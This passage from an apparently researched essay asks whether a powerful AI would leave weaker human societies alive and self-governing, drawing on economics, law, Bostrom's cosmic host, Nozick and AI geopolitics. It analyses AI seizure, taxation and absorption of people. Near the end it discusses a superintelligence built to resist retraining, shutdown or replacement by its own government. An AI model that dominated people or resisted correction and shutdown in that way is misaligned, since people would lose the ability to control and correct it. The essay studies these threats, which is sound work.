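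Salib and Goldstein agree that legal rights wouldn't restrain an AI that strong, though they think only a very powerful AI would escape this restraint. They also cite evidence that trade promotes peace: there is less violence today between Hindus and Muslims in Indian cities where the two groups have a history of trading. But neither community could have taken everything the other owned without a fight, as the outsiders' AI could on the island.

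### A ruler with a lasting stake

Even an AI that nobody can resist may want weaker agents to stay productive. The economist Mancur Olson compared a bandit who robs a village and moves on with one who settles there. The settled bandit takes only a share each year, because people who expect to lose everything stop producing. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, applies this reasoning to an AI that wants people's zinc and cares nothing for their welfare.

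The AI can seize almost everything this year, which brings in S, and then get a smaller amount, s, in every later year. Or it can collect a tax, T, every year. If δ is the value it puts on a gain next year compared with the same gain now, taxing is at least as good as seizing when:

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Suppose the islanders mine 100 tonnes of zinc a year. The AI could take 90 tonnes this year, but the discouraged miners would then produce so little that it would get only 10 tonnes in each later year. Or it could tax them 50 tonnes every year. The AI does better by taxing if it values next year's zinc more than half as much as this year's. Thompson expects AIs to be patient enough for this because they have no natural lifespan.

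This works only because the AI in the example needs the miners. If it could replace them with robots and get 60 tonnes a year, the condition would become δ × 30 ≥ 40, which is impossible because δ is less than 1. Thompson excludes this case by assuming that the yearly tax always exceeds what the AI would get in the years after a seizure. The defence of that assumption is comparative advantage, so the argument fails where trade does. A patient AI is then worse for the islanders, since it will accept a year of losses while it builds robots in return for centuries of extra zinc.

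Thompson also considers people who can move to another AI's territory. The local AI would take less to keep them, but only if it wanted them to stay. In the early nineteenth century, many landlords in the Scottish Highlands made money from kelp, seaweed that their tenants gathered and burned for its ash, and they supported a law that made emigration more expensive. After the price of kelp collapsed in the 1820s, sheep were worth more to them than tenants. Landlords evicted people in large numbers and sometimes paid for their passage to Canada.

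In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything and no interest in the islanders' future. The islanders could respond by producing just enough to live on and demanding payment in advance for anything more. This idea comes from the economist Peter Leeson's work on banditry in precolonial west central Africa. An AI can't steal zinc that nobody has mined, so it might pay to have it mined. But if the AI can mine, it doesn't need to pay anyone for the ore in the ground.

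An AI might instead depend on people to keep it running. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models this mathematically. Copies of the same AI share weaknesses, so one fault can disable many of them at once. If people put more effort into restoring the kinds of AI that have helped them, those kinds can spread, even though helping uses up resources. This advantage can disappear once AIs can restore themselves, or once there are too many AIs for human help to make much difference. Even if some helpfulness survives, it may be too little to stop the human population from declining. The islanders couldn't count on any of this, because the outsiders would be the ones restoring their AI.

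### A law among the strong

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Prefer Law to Values* that people should worry less about whether future robots share their values and more about whether robots and humans share a law. Someone choosing a country to retire to looks for low prices, pleasant company and a law that protects their savings, not for people with identical tastes. Hanson thinks humans could live comfortably among far more capable robots, as long as the robots used the same law to keep the peace among themselves.

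*Might law save us from uncaring AI?* explains why powerful agents might protect weak ones. A law holds when members of a large group are committed to siding with whoever is under attack. Anyone who wants to rob the weak must persuade a majority, measured by power, to switch sides at the same time, and each person they approach might report them. Those who join also set a precedent that the next majority might follow by robbing them.

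Suppose five equally strong AIs each own 1,000 units of wealth and the islanders own 60. Three of the AIs could overpower everyone else and take 20 units each from the islanders. If this raised each robber's chance of losing everything later by five percentage points, each would lose 50 units on average, so they would do better to obey the law. But if the islanders owned 600 units, each robber would gain 200 and be better off robbing them. The law therefore protects the weak best when they own little that the strong want. It doesn't protect them at all from an AI that is stronger than everyone else combined, because that AI already has most of the power by itself.

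The essay's other worry is that robbing the islanders sets hardly any precedent if everybody sees a clear line between them and other people and regards them as a special case. In the example, if the robbers' own risk rose by only one percentage point, they would gain 20 and lose 10 on average. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. Federal troops removed most of the Cherokee six years later anyway, and white Americans went on trusting the courts to protect their own land.

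The essay recommends blurring the line through friendships and trade between humans and robots, many different kinds of robot, and one legal system for everyone. It warns against separate legal systems like those of foreign nations. This is awkward for the islanders, who want to keep their own council and courts, because these would mark them out as people whom the strong could rob without threatening one another.

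Retirees also have a protection that the islanders lack, because most workers expect to grow old and want the law to protect them when they do. No AI expects to become an islander, but it might expect somebody to build a stronger AI, or suspect that one already exists elsewhere. It could then want a general rule that the strong spare the weak.

### Inferiors and superiors

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge discussed the Meta-Golden Rule, under which you should treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you, in his 1993 essay "The Coming Technological Singularity". He attributed the rule to the mathematician I. J. Good, who had predicted in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" would design even better machines, but Vinge couldn't find where Good had written it. Much earlier, the Roman philosopher Seneca gave nearly the same advice about slaves in his 47th letter.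 Seneca wanted masters to be kind to their slaves and eat with them, but he didn't ask masters to free them.

What Good's rule requires depends on what the stronger agent would want for itself. An AI that likes running its own affairs should let the islanders run theirs. But an AI that cares only about total happiness might be glad to be absorbed by a wiser superior that would produce more happiness with the AI's resources. In that case, the rule would allow it to absorb the islanders.

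Andrew Haley, an American lawyer and pioneer of space law, proposed a rule in the 1950s that avoids this problem. He used "metalaw" to mean the law that should govern dealings between different intelligent species, and his basic principle was to treat others as they want to be treated. An AI that followed it would leave the islanders alone if they wanted that. Taken literally, however, the principle would also require the AI to give them anything they asked for.

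The Austrian lawyer Ernst Fasan worked out a more limited version in *Relations with Alien Intelligences* (1970), starting from Kant's ethics. In his version, no species has to do the impossible or destroy itself for another. All species have equal rights in principle, and each has a right to self-determination and its own living space. Preserving one species takes priority over developing another, and helping others is an ethical principle but not a legal duty. These principles would forbid the AI to annex the island but leave it legally free to withhold its medicine.

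Haley and Fasan described what a fair law would require, but an AI that cares nothing for the islanders' autonomy would still need a reason to obey it. Vinge saw the same problem in Good's rule, whose payoff he called hard to articulate. Being kind to the islanders helps the AI only if how it treats them is somehow connected to how a stronger agent treats it.

### The cosmic host

Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, suggests what the connection might be. In outline:

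1. There is probably a "cosmic host", meaning one or more powers whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. They might be advanced civilisations, superintelligent AIs, a god, or people running our world as a simulation.
2. The host may not directly control our region, but it may care what happens here.
3. It may be able to influence us anyway. It could make its actions elsewhere depend on what it predicts we will do, or deal with us when we eventually meet.
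4. Its members may have developed shared norms.
5. If they have, we have prudential reasons to respect those norms, and probably moral ones, much as a guest has reason to follow the rules of the house.
6. So any superintelligence we build should be a good cosmic citizen, which follows the host's norms and doesn't push its own values too hard.

The argument protects the islanders only if these norms forbid the strong to absorb the weak. Bostrom doesn't claim that they do, though some of the examples suggest it. In one, a strong passenger in a shared sleeping compartment has moral reason to leave the window open because everybody else wants it open. In another, parents hope their child will take over the family farm but refuse to inject a serum that would guarantee it.

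If the further premise is true, even a small chance that a host exists could matter. Suppose the island is worth one millionth of everything the AI will ever own, and the host would take everything from an AI that absorbed it. A chance of more than one in a million would then be enough reason to hold back. But a different host might punish an AI for letting islanders die when it could have taken over and saved them. The two threats cancel out unless the AI has reason to think one host is more likely than the other.

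There may also be nobody watching. As far as anyone can tell, no outside power intervened when empires on Earth destroyed weaker peoples. Perhaps the host couldn't reach us or is interested only in superintelligences. But if the host leaves no trace, the AI has very little evidence about what the host wants.

Its norms might not favour the weak either. Bostrom lists several ways civilisations could share influence over them, including one vote per person, one vote per joule of free energy, and more votes for the more powerful. He adds that we shouldn't insist on whichever system seems fairest to us. If votes depended on energy, an island with a few power stations would have almost no say compared with an AI that had surrounded a star with solar panels.

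Critics also argued in 2026 that a rule is domination rather than a norm if it holds only because the strongest party can impose it with almost no effort, and that our reasons for obeying it would be mostly prudential. Advanced civilisations might be indifferent to everyone else, or might hide from one another. Even if they wanted to agree on norms, sending a message across the Milky Way and getting a reply would take about 200,000 years. Alien minds might not reason their way to the same norms, and an AI might need evidence, such as a signal from space, to discover those norms.

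Distance would matter less if agents could coordinate without communicating. Suppose many AIs form a chain in which each is stronger than the next, and none knows its own place. An AI might expect others that think as it does to reach the same decision. If it spares the islanders, that is evidence that a stronger AI will spare it, even though its choice has no effect on the stronger AI. Philosophers disagree about whether such evidence is a reason to act.

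For those who accept this reasoning, even a slight similarity between the AI and a stronger one could be enough to justify holding back. If the AI would gain 1 unit by absorbing the island and lose 1,000 by being absorbed, it should hold back as long as doing so makes a stronger AI more than 0.1 percentage points likelier to spare it. But the two AIs must be similar in how they make this decision, and an AI trained by different people to serve different principals might reason quite differently.

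The chain also depends on the strongest AI not knowing that it is the strongest. If it knew, it would have nothing to fear and could absorb the second strongest. If the second strongest knew this, it would gain nothing by sparing the third, and so on down to the islanders.

### Survival or self-government?

As long as the AI needs the islanders' work, it has a good reason to keep them alive, because it can trade with them or tax them. Once it no longer needs their work, they have to rely on a law among strong AIs or on the small chance that a stronger agent will judge it. These are likely to restrain the AI only if the island is worth very little to it, which is much less likely while the AI is confined to Earth.

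The AI could also keep the islanders alive without letting them govern themselves. Thompson finds that the same logic applies to an AI that enslaves people. A patient owner would give its workers food, education and healthcare whenever this increased what it could take from them in the long run. It would also close the council if the council ran the mines badly, and it would have little reason to care for an islander who was too old to work. Thompson notes that rulers have sometimes limited their own power, for example by fixing taxes, so that their subjects would invest more. The islanders might therefore keep some freedoms, but only those that made them more productive.

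Hanson's law would protect an islander's house and savings whether or not she worked. But people who retire abroad usually live under laws that others make. Salib and Goldstein point out that American courts enforce the contracts of immigrants who can't vote in many elections. The islanders could likewise keep their houses and savings but lose their council.

Of these reasons, fear of a stronger agent comes closest to protecting self-government, because an AI that wants to keep making its own decisions would have to let the islanders do the same. This reason also has the least evidence behind it, and an AI could try to satisfy it while giving up little. The AI might move the islanders to a comfortable reserve, take their island, and keep records good enough to restore the council if anyone stronger ever objected.

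## Arrangements for independent societies beside a powerful AI

Self-interest might lead a powerful AI to keep the islanders alive on a comfortable reserve, but it probably wouldn't lead the AI to let them keep their council. Several writers have proposed arrangements in which many self-governing societies could live beside something much stronger than any of them. We can compare these proposals by asking who enforces the rules, who can leave and where they can go, what happens to children, how people divide resources, and what would stop the societies from slowly becoming alike.

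### A framework for many utopias

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick doubted that any one society could be ideal for Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and the Buddha, so he looked for rules that would let people try out many societies.

He started with a thought experiment in which you can imagine any world and it comes into being with you in it. Everyone else there can do the same, and can leave for the world they have imagined. If you imagine a world of slaves who serve you, they leave at once and you end up alone. A world is stable only if nobody in it can imagine another lasting world they would rather live in.

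Real people have to share one world, so Nozick proposed a framework in which they may found, join and leave communities, but no community may impose its vision on outsiders. A community can be as strict with its own members as they will accept. Above the communities there is only a minimal state, which protects people against force, theft and fraud and enforces contracts. It doesn't redistribute wealth, because Nozick thought people were entitled to whatever they had acquired fairly. He was less sure about children. He thought somebody must tell them about other ways of life, but he could see why a strict community might not want its young people to know about a sexually free community a hundred miles away.

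The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described a similar world in more detail in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). A wizard reveals a chain of empty islands and gives a free ship to any group of like-minded people large enough to start a colony. The wizard's government, UniGov, has an army that stops communities from invading one another. UniGov also stops them from polluting one another or sending media into a community that doesn't want it.

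UniGov gives a free ticket to anyone who wants to leave a community, and the capital accepts people who have nowhere else to go. It also enforces strict laws on child-rearing. Every child must take a class in which a UniGov representative describes the other communities and explains how to leave.

Alexander wants that class to give children a basic view of the world without brainwashing them, but a community that believes outsiders are damned would say that it teaches a rival religion. In an essay for the Cosmos Institute, the philosopher Rebecca Lowe argues that liberalism means "many things go", not "anything goes", because a commitment to freedom rules out some ways of life, such as enslaving people. UniGov could defend the class on similar grounds, admitting that it isn't neutral and that it sides with children who might want to leave.

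### An AI that only prevents force

An AI could take the wizard's place with far fewer duties. In the simplest version, it would only stop societies from attacking one another. It wouldn't need any opinion about schools or religion, and people could check fairly easily whether it was keeping to its job, since an invasion is easier to recognise than brainwashing.

But societies can ruin one another without force. A rich neighbour could poison the island's fishing grounds, buy its harbour or persuade its voters to abolish the council, and the AI would let all of this happen. The AI would also dominate every society it protected, because anything that can stop every army can probably do whatever else it likes.

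### A patchwork of communities

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome*, prefer a society with no single power at the top. They compare society to a patchwork quilt of communities that disagree about fundamental matters. Courts, legislatures, conventions and habits of compromise hold these communities together, and can work among people who share few values, just as drivers of different religions can obey the same traffic laws.

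Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, plan for permanent disagreement among people. They reject the assumption, made in many plans for aligning AI, that people would eventually agree if they had enough time, information and freedom from bias. They want communities to shape the behaviour of the AI systems they use, within wider limits, and many overlapping bodies to share authority over AI. The island's hospitals could then use an AI that followed the island's customs, even if outsiders had built the underlying model.

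Leibo and colleagues think the main danger is that one agent or coalition becomes strong enough to threaten the whole quilt. The islanders already live beside such an agent. In case an AI could ignore or manipulate people's feedback, they say we should design decentralised feedback mechanisms that grow stronger under attack. Such mechanisms would help the islanders a great deal, but the proposal is more a goal than a way of reaching it. Some of the conventions that Leibo and colleagues describe are also backed by force. One example is the desegregation of American schools, which the federal government could impose on resisting states because it was stronger than they were.

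### Keeping options open

William MacAskill's *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) proposes that humanity aim for a "viatopia", a society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares humanity to lost adventurers who should climb to higher ground before choosing a direction. A viatopia would probably have material abundance, very little risk of catastrophe, ways of avoiding war, and a wide range of possible futures still open to it. MacAskill does not specify which institutions it would have.

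A footnote in another version of the essay, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, precisely defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. If such an outcome is worth 100, a society with a 60% chance of reaching it and a 40% chance of producing nothing of value has an expected value of 60, so it qualifies.

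The definition of viatopia doesn't by itself protect the island's independence. If the world's expected value is 60 with an independent island and 61 without one, both worlds are viatopias, and the second is slightly better. MacAskill's wish to keep many futures open gives the AI some reason to spare the council, but the AI could keep plenty of options open for the world while eliminating all of the island's options. He also lets people judge a future by how it came about, so someone who thinks conquest spoils a future could refuse to count the second world as near-best.

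A 2026 survey, *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, raises a further problem for plans to reflect before committing to anything. Making the world safe enough for a long reflection might require irreversible decisions about world government, space settlement and AI, which are the decisions people were supposed to reflect on first. Somebody would also have to decide when the reflection was over, and the islanders might then lose their protection.

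### Dividing the territory for good

Humans and AIs could instead agree on a permanent border. The survey describes a "cosmic bargain" in which humans accept a limited share of the universe and the AIs take the rest. A related proposal, "stratified utopia", gives the region around Earth to people who care about family, parties and sacred sites, and the distant galaxies to those who want to fill the universe with as much value as possible. Each side could get about 99% of what it wants.

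People would need something to bargain with and some way of knowing the AIs would keep the deal. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* points out that if we could read an AI's mind well enough to trust its promise, we could probably have built an aligned AI in the first place. If the AI could take everything, the bargain might be a single offer that humans could only accept or refuse.

A permanent border is also a problem for a society that keeps growing. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. A society that already used all the solar energy reaching Earth, and whose energy use grew by 1% a year, would need the sun's entire output after roughly 2,100 years. Its members would then live within a limit that they never agreed to and couldn't renegotiate.

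The table compares the proposals. Where a proposal leaves a question open, the table gives the most natural reading.

| Proposal | Who enforces it | Who can leave, and to where | Children | Resources | What slows convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's framework | A minimal state | Anyone, to a community that will have them | Somebody must tell them about alternatives | People keep what they acquired fairly | People's different tastes |
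| Archipelago | UniGov and its army | Anyone, at least to the capital | A compulsory class and a way out | Free ships and empty land, with some taxes | Communities can keep out media |
| AI that only prevents force | The AI | Anyone whose own society lets them go | Each society decides | Societies keep what they hold | Safety from conquest |
| Patchwork | Many overlapping bodies | Local rules decide | Local rules decide | Negotiation and local property rules | No group may dominate, and communities shape their own AI |
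| Viatopia | Open | Open | Open | Abundance, with the division open | A commitment to keeping options open |
| Permanent division | The AIs, or incentives that make the deal hold | Humans can move only within their share | They inherit the deal | Fixed shares | A border between humans and AIs |

### The 200,000 under two of the proposals

Archipelago addresses each obstacle that might be keeping the 200,000 on the island. UniGov pays for the ticket, protects anyone on the way to its embassy, and lets them into the capital. A group of 200,000 could also found its own society if any empty land remained.

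The council would lose 2% of its people. If it had spent $50,000 educating each of them, it would also lose the benefit of $10 billion in spending. Alexander suggests higher taxes for people who benefit from a community's schools and then move away to avoid paying for them. They might pay these taxes to UniGov instead of their old community, so that nobody has to fund a government that oppressed them.

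Alexander hopes that oppressors would behave better for fear of losing workers. That could work on the island today, but not once machines did most of the jobs. Archipelago's punishment for stopping someone from leaving is also far too crude. UniGov burns the community's city and salts its fields, which would hurt the people the rule protects. An AI could instead open the border and detain the officials responsible.

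An AI that only prevented force between societies would leave the 200,000 where they are, because the council's guards use force only against their own people. If a friendly country sent armed ships to collect them, the AI would turn the ships back because they were a foreign fleet entering the island's waters. It would then be helping the council to hold the 200,000, much as British troops protected Indian princes from rebellion.

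A rule against using force on anyone trying to leave would fix this. But the AI would then need to know what happened inside the island, and somebody would have to give the 200,000 a place to go, so the AI's job would soon look a lot like UniGov's.

### What an exit right needs

People who are free to leave may stay even where they are badly off. Alexander notes that Americans can easily move between fifty states with different taxes, schools and gun laws, but few move for political reasons. Family, friends, property and jobs keep people in place. So if most islanders stayed after the border opened, that wouldn't show they were happy with the council.

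A community can also make the outside world unbearable to its own members. *Book Review* (2017), Alexander's review of *Legal Systems Very Different From Ours*, quotes an account of Romani courts that enforced their rulings by threatening to exclude people. The community considered outsiders unclean because they didn't follow its purity rules, and outsiders were prejudiced against Romani people. A person who left would have had to live among people whom they had learned to avoid and who didn't want them.

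Digital minds make this problem worse. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* points out that someone could design a mind that would never want to leave, even if its life was going badly and it had a free ticket out. To prevent this, the enforcer would have to control what kinds of minds people may create, which would give it much more power. Distance could also make exit hard to define, since the society a traveller had chosen might change beyond recognition during a journey between stars.

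When people do leave, those who stay may be worse off. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that easy exit can weaken an organisation by removing the members who would have complained most effectively. If all 200,000 dissenters left the island, the council would face less opposition, and an islander who came to share their views ten years later would have fewer allies.

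A useful right to leave a society would include reliable information about other places, affordable travel, another society that must admit those who leave, and safety for the relatives who stay. A right to return would also help, because people could try another society without giving up their own.

### Free movement and slow convergence

Exit rights may also make societies more alike. Suppose 0.5% of a small society's people move to the largest society each year, nobody returns, and births balance deaths. Without any coercion, the small society loses about 39% of its people in a century and 78% in three centuries.

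Large societies have attractions. *exit voice and empire* (2014) cites Roman roads and law, British railways and the metric system, and argues that people often gain more by slightly changing a dominant group than by building their own. MacAskill welcomes some convergence. In his "morally exploratory world", the best societies win out over time through people's free choices.

People leaving a society is fine as long as they choose freely. The first people to leave an island for better hospitals abroad do. But if enough nurses go with them, the island's hospitals close, and the remaining islanders have to leave even if they want to stay. Archipelago's limits on outside media would slow such changes, but they would also keep adults ignorant of their alternatives. The AI could do more to preserve variety by making its medicine available everywhere, so that nobody had to change societies to get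 it.

### Nobody can leave the enforcer

If a community's council won't let people leave, a stronger authority has to overrule it, and nobody can have a right to leave that authority. An islander who moves to Archipelago's capital is still under UniGov, the central government. Liberal countries have a similar problem, since their citizens can't opt out of the courts that protect their rights, but those citizens can at least move to another country. Nobody could move beyond the reach of a single AI that enforced exit rights everywhere.

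The enforcer's rules might also have to be permanent, but then a rule against imposing permanent rules would seem to violate itself. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* suggests treating the framework like a constitution, which people can amend with broad agreement. For this to work, the AI would have to obey amendments that reduced its own power, and the societies would need some way of knowing that it would.

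Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* proposes that many humans and AIs cooperate voluntarily and, instead of relying on a single enforcer, hold one another in check as the branches of government do under the US Constitution. Like Hanson's law among robots, this arrangement depends on no member becoming too powerful. *Welcome New Players* warns that it could fail if one member grew nearly as large as the rest of the world combined.

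### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A present-day country might become that large without attacking anyone. Tom Davidson examines the possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Countries have typically doubled their output about every 30 years, and two countries that grow at the same rate stay the same size relative to each other. Once AI and robots can do all the work, though, a country can turn its output into more workers, who produce more output. Growth could then keep speeding up, and larger economies would grow faster. Davidson models this as:

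Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k sets the pace. Suppose one country starts with 60% of world output and another with 40%, and they don't trade or share technology. By the time the first has grown tenfold, the second has grown only 2.5-fold, and the first's share has risen to 86%. When the first has grown a hundredfold, its share is 98%.

Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If the other countries traded with one another, their bloc would have 75% and would outgrow the United States. So Davidson concludes that a country needs to start with more than half of world output. Britain's share rose about eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. This estimate works if the eightfold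 rise applies to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

The biggest obstacle to one country outgrowing the rest of the world is that other countries can copy new technology. They also have most of the world's factories and workers, so American AI companies would earn a lot by helping German factories build robots, which would then be in Germany. Davidson tentatively thinks the leading country could probably do it anyway, eventually producing over 99% of global output, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely case is an American-led bloc that tries to outgrow authoritarian countries.

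Someone replying to the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects copying to become much harder once AIs do all the research, because spies will have no human employees who know the secrets to recruit. They conclude that even a small nation with a big enough head start could outgrow the rest of the world, unless other countries attacked it or imposed a very strict embargo.

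Resources in space could make a temporary lead permanent. If a country with 90% of world output claimed 90% of the solar system, others could catch up with its technology later and still have only a tenth of the resources. An AI that only prevented societies from using force against each other would have no reason to interfere, because the country would have made its claim without attacking anyone.

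### The vassal's wager

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a decisive advantage could take international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy", from a world with no authority above states to one where a single state is above the rest. This would leave most countries in the islanders' position.

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) considers what middle powers could do if AI progress is fast and no international agreement prevents dangerous AI. Middle powers are countries with some influence but too few resources to compete in the AI race. They might resort to what the paper calls the Vassal's Wager, in which a country allies with one superpower and hopes it wins.

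For a country's bet on a patron to succeed, the patron has to win the AI race, keep control of its AI, avoid a major war, and then respect its ally's sovereignty when nothing forces it to. If the patron has a 50% chance of winning, and each later condition has an 80% chance of holding given the earlier ones, the bet succeeds 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 26% of the time. These figures are invented, but they show that a country with a fairly trustworthy patron could still be making a bad bet.

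Most middle powers have little to threaten the superpowers with. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay AI projects by withholding chips or the equipment to make them, but *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that superpowers will build their own supply chains within a few years. Countries with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, but they would struggle to define exactly what would trigger an attack, and they couldn't carry out the threat in small steps.

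Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* is less pessimistic about choosing a patron. It describes how the United Arab Emirates gave up hopes of full technological independence in exchange for advanced American AI. It considers the country dependent but "a valued partner, not a vassal state", because Emirati money and energy are useful to the United States. However, a superpower whose economy had outgrown the rest of the world's would need its partners' money much less.

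### What could make the wager reasonable

Like the islanders, a middle power would need an assurance that still held if the stronger party changed its mind. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that middle powers demand the same commercial access to the best AI as American companies, and comparable access for their armed forces. They wouldn't have to rely on goodwill indefinitely, because using the best AI in their own factories and armies may keep them strong enough to defend their interests.

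To get such terms, middle powers need an alternative. The post argues that they should be willing to side with China if the United States refuses them access, since the Americans need their chips and diplomatic support. The patron could also leave some essential steps of chip-making to its allies, who could check for themselves that it had done so. The allies could then threaten to withhold that work, at least until the patron learned to do it at home.

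Middle powers could also combine their resources. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that they currently have to choose between depending on American or Chinese AI and being weak without it, and that together they have enough talent and resources to seek an alternative. A follow-up to the paper on the Vassal's Wager recommends a binding agreement among middle powers to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence, even if the superpowers don't cooperate at first. If the agreement worked, middle powers wouldn't have to make the wager.

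The strongest assurance would be a superintelligence that refused to help its own government crush other countries. The United States could still become as rich as it liked, and other countries would have less reason to attack its data centres. But the refusal would have to survive every attempt to retrain the AI, switch it off or replace it. As *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* admits, the Americans would have to permanently hand political and military power to an AI, which they might think insane. Other countries would also struggle to verify the arrangement, because besides inspecting the AI's training, they would have to predict who would win a fight between the AI and the people trying to regain control.

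More modest versions of this are easier to verify. A government could publish the instructions its military AI follows, require the AI to obey international law, and let foreign inspectors test it. These measures wouldn't stop a government determined to cheat, but they would make cheating slower and more visible while other countries could still respond. The post advises middle powers to start asking for these measures now, because a country that waits until its patron produces most of the world's output will have very little left to offer or withhold.
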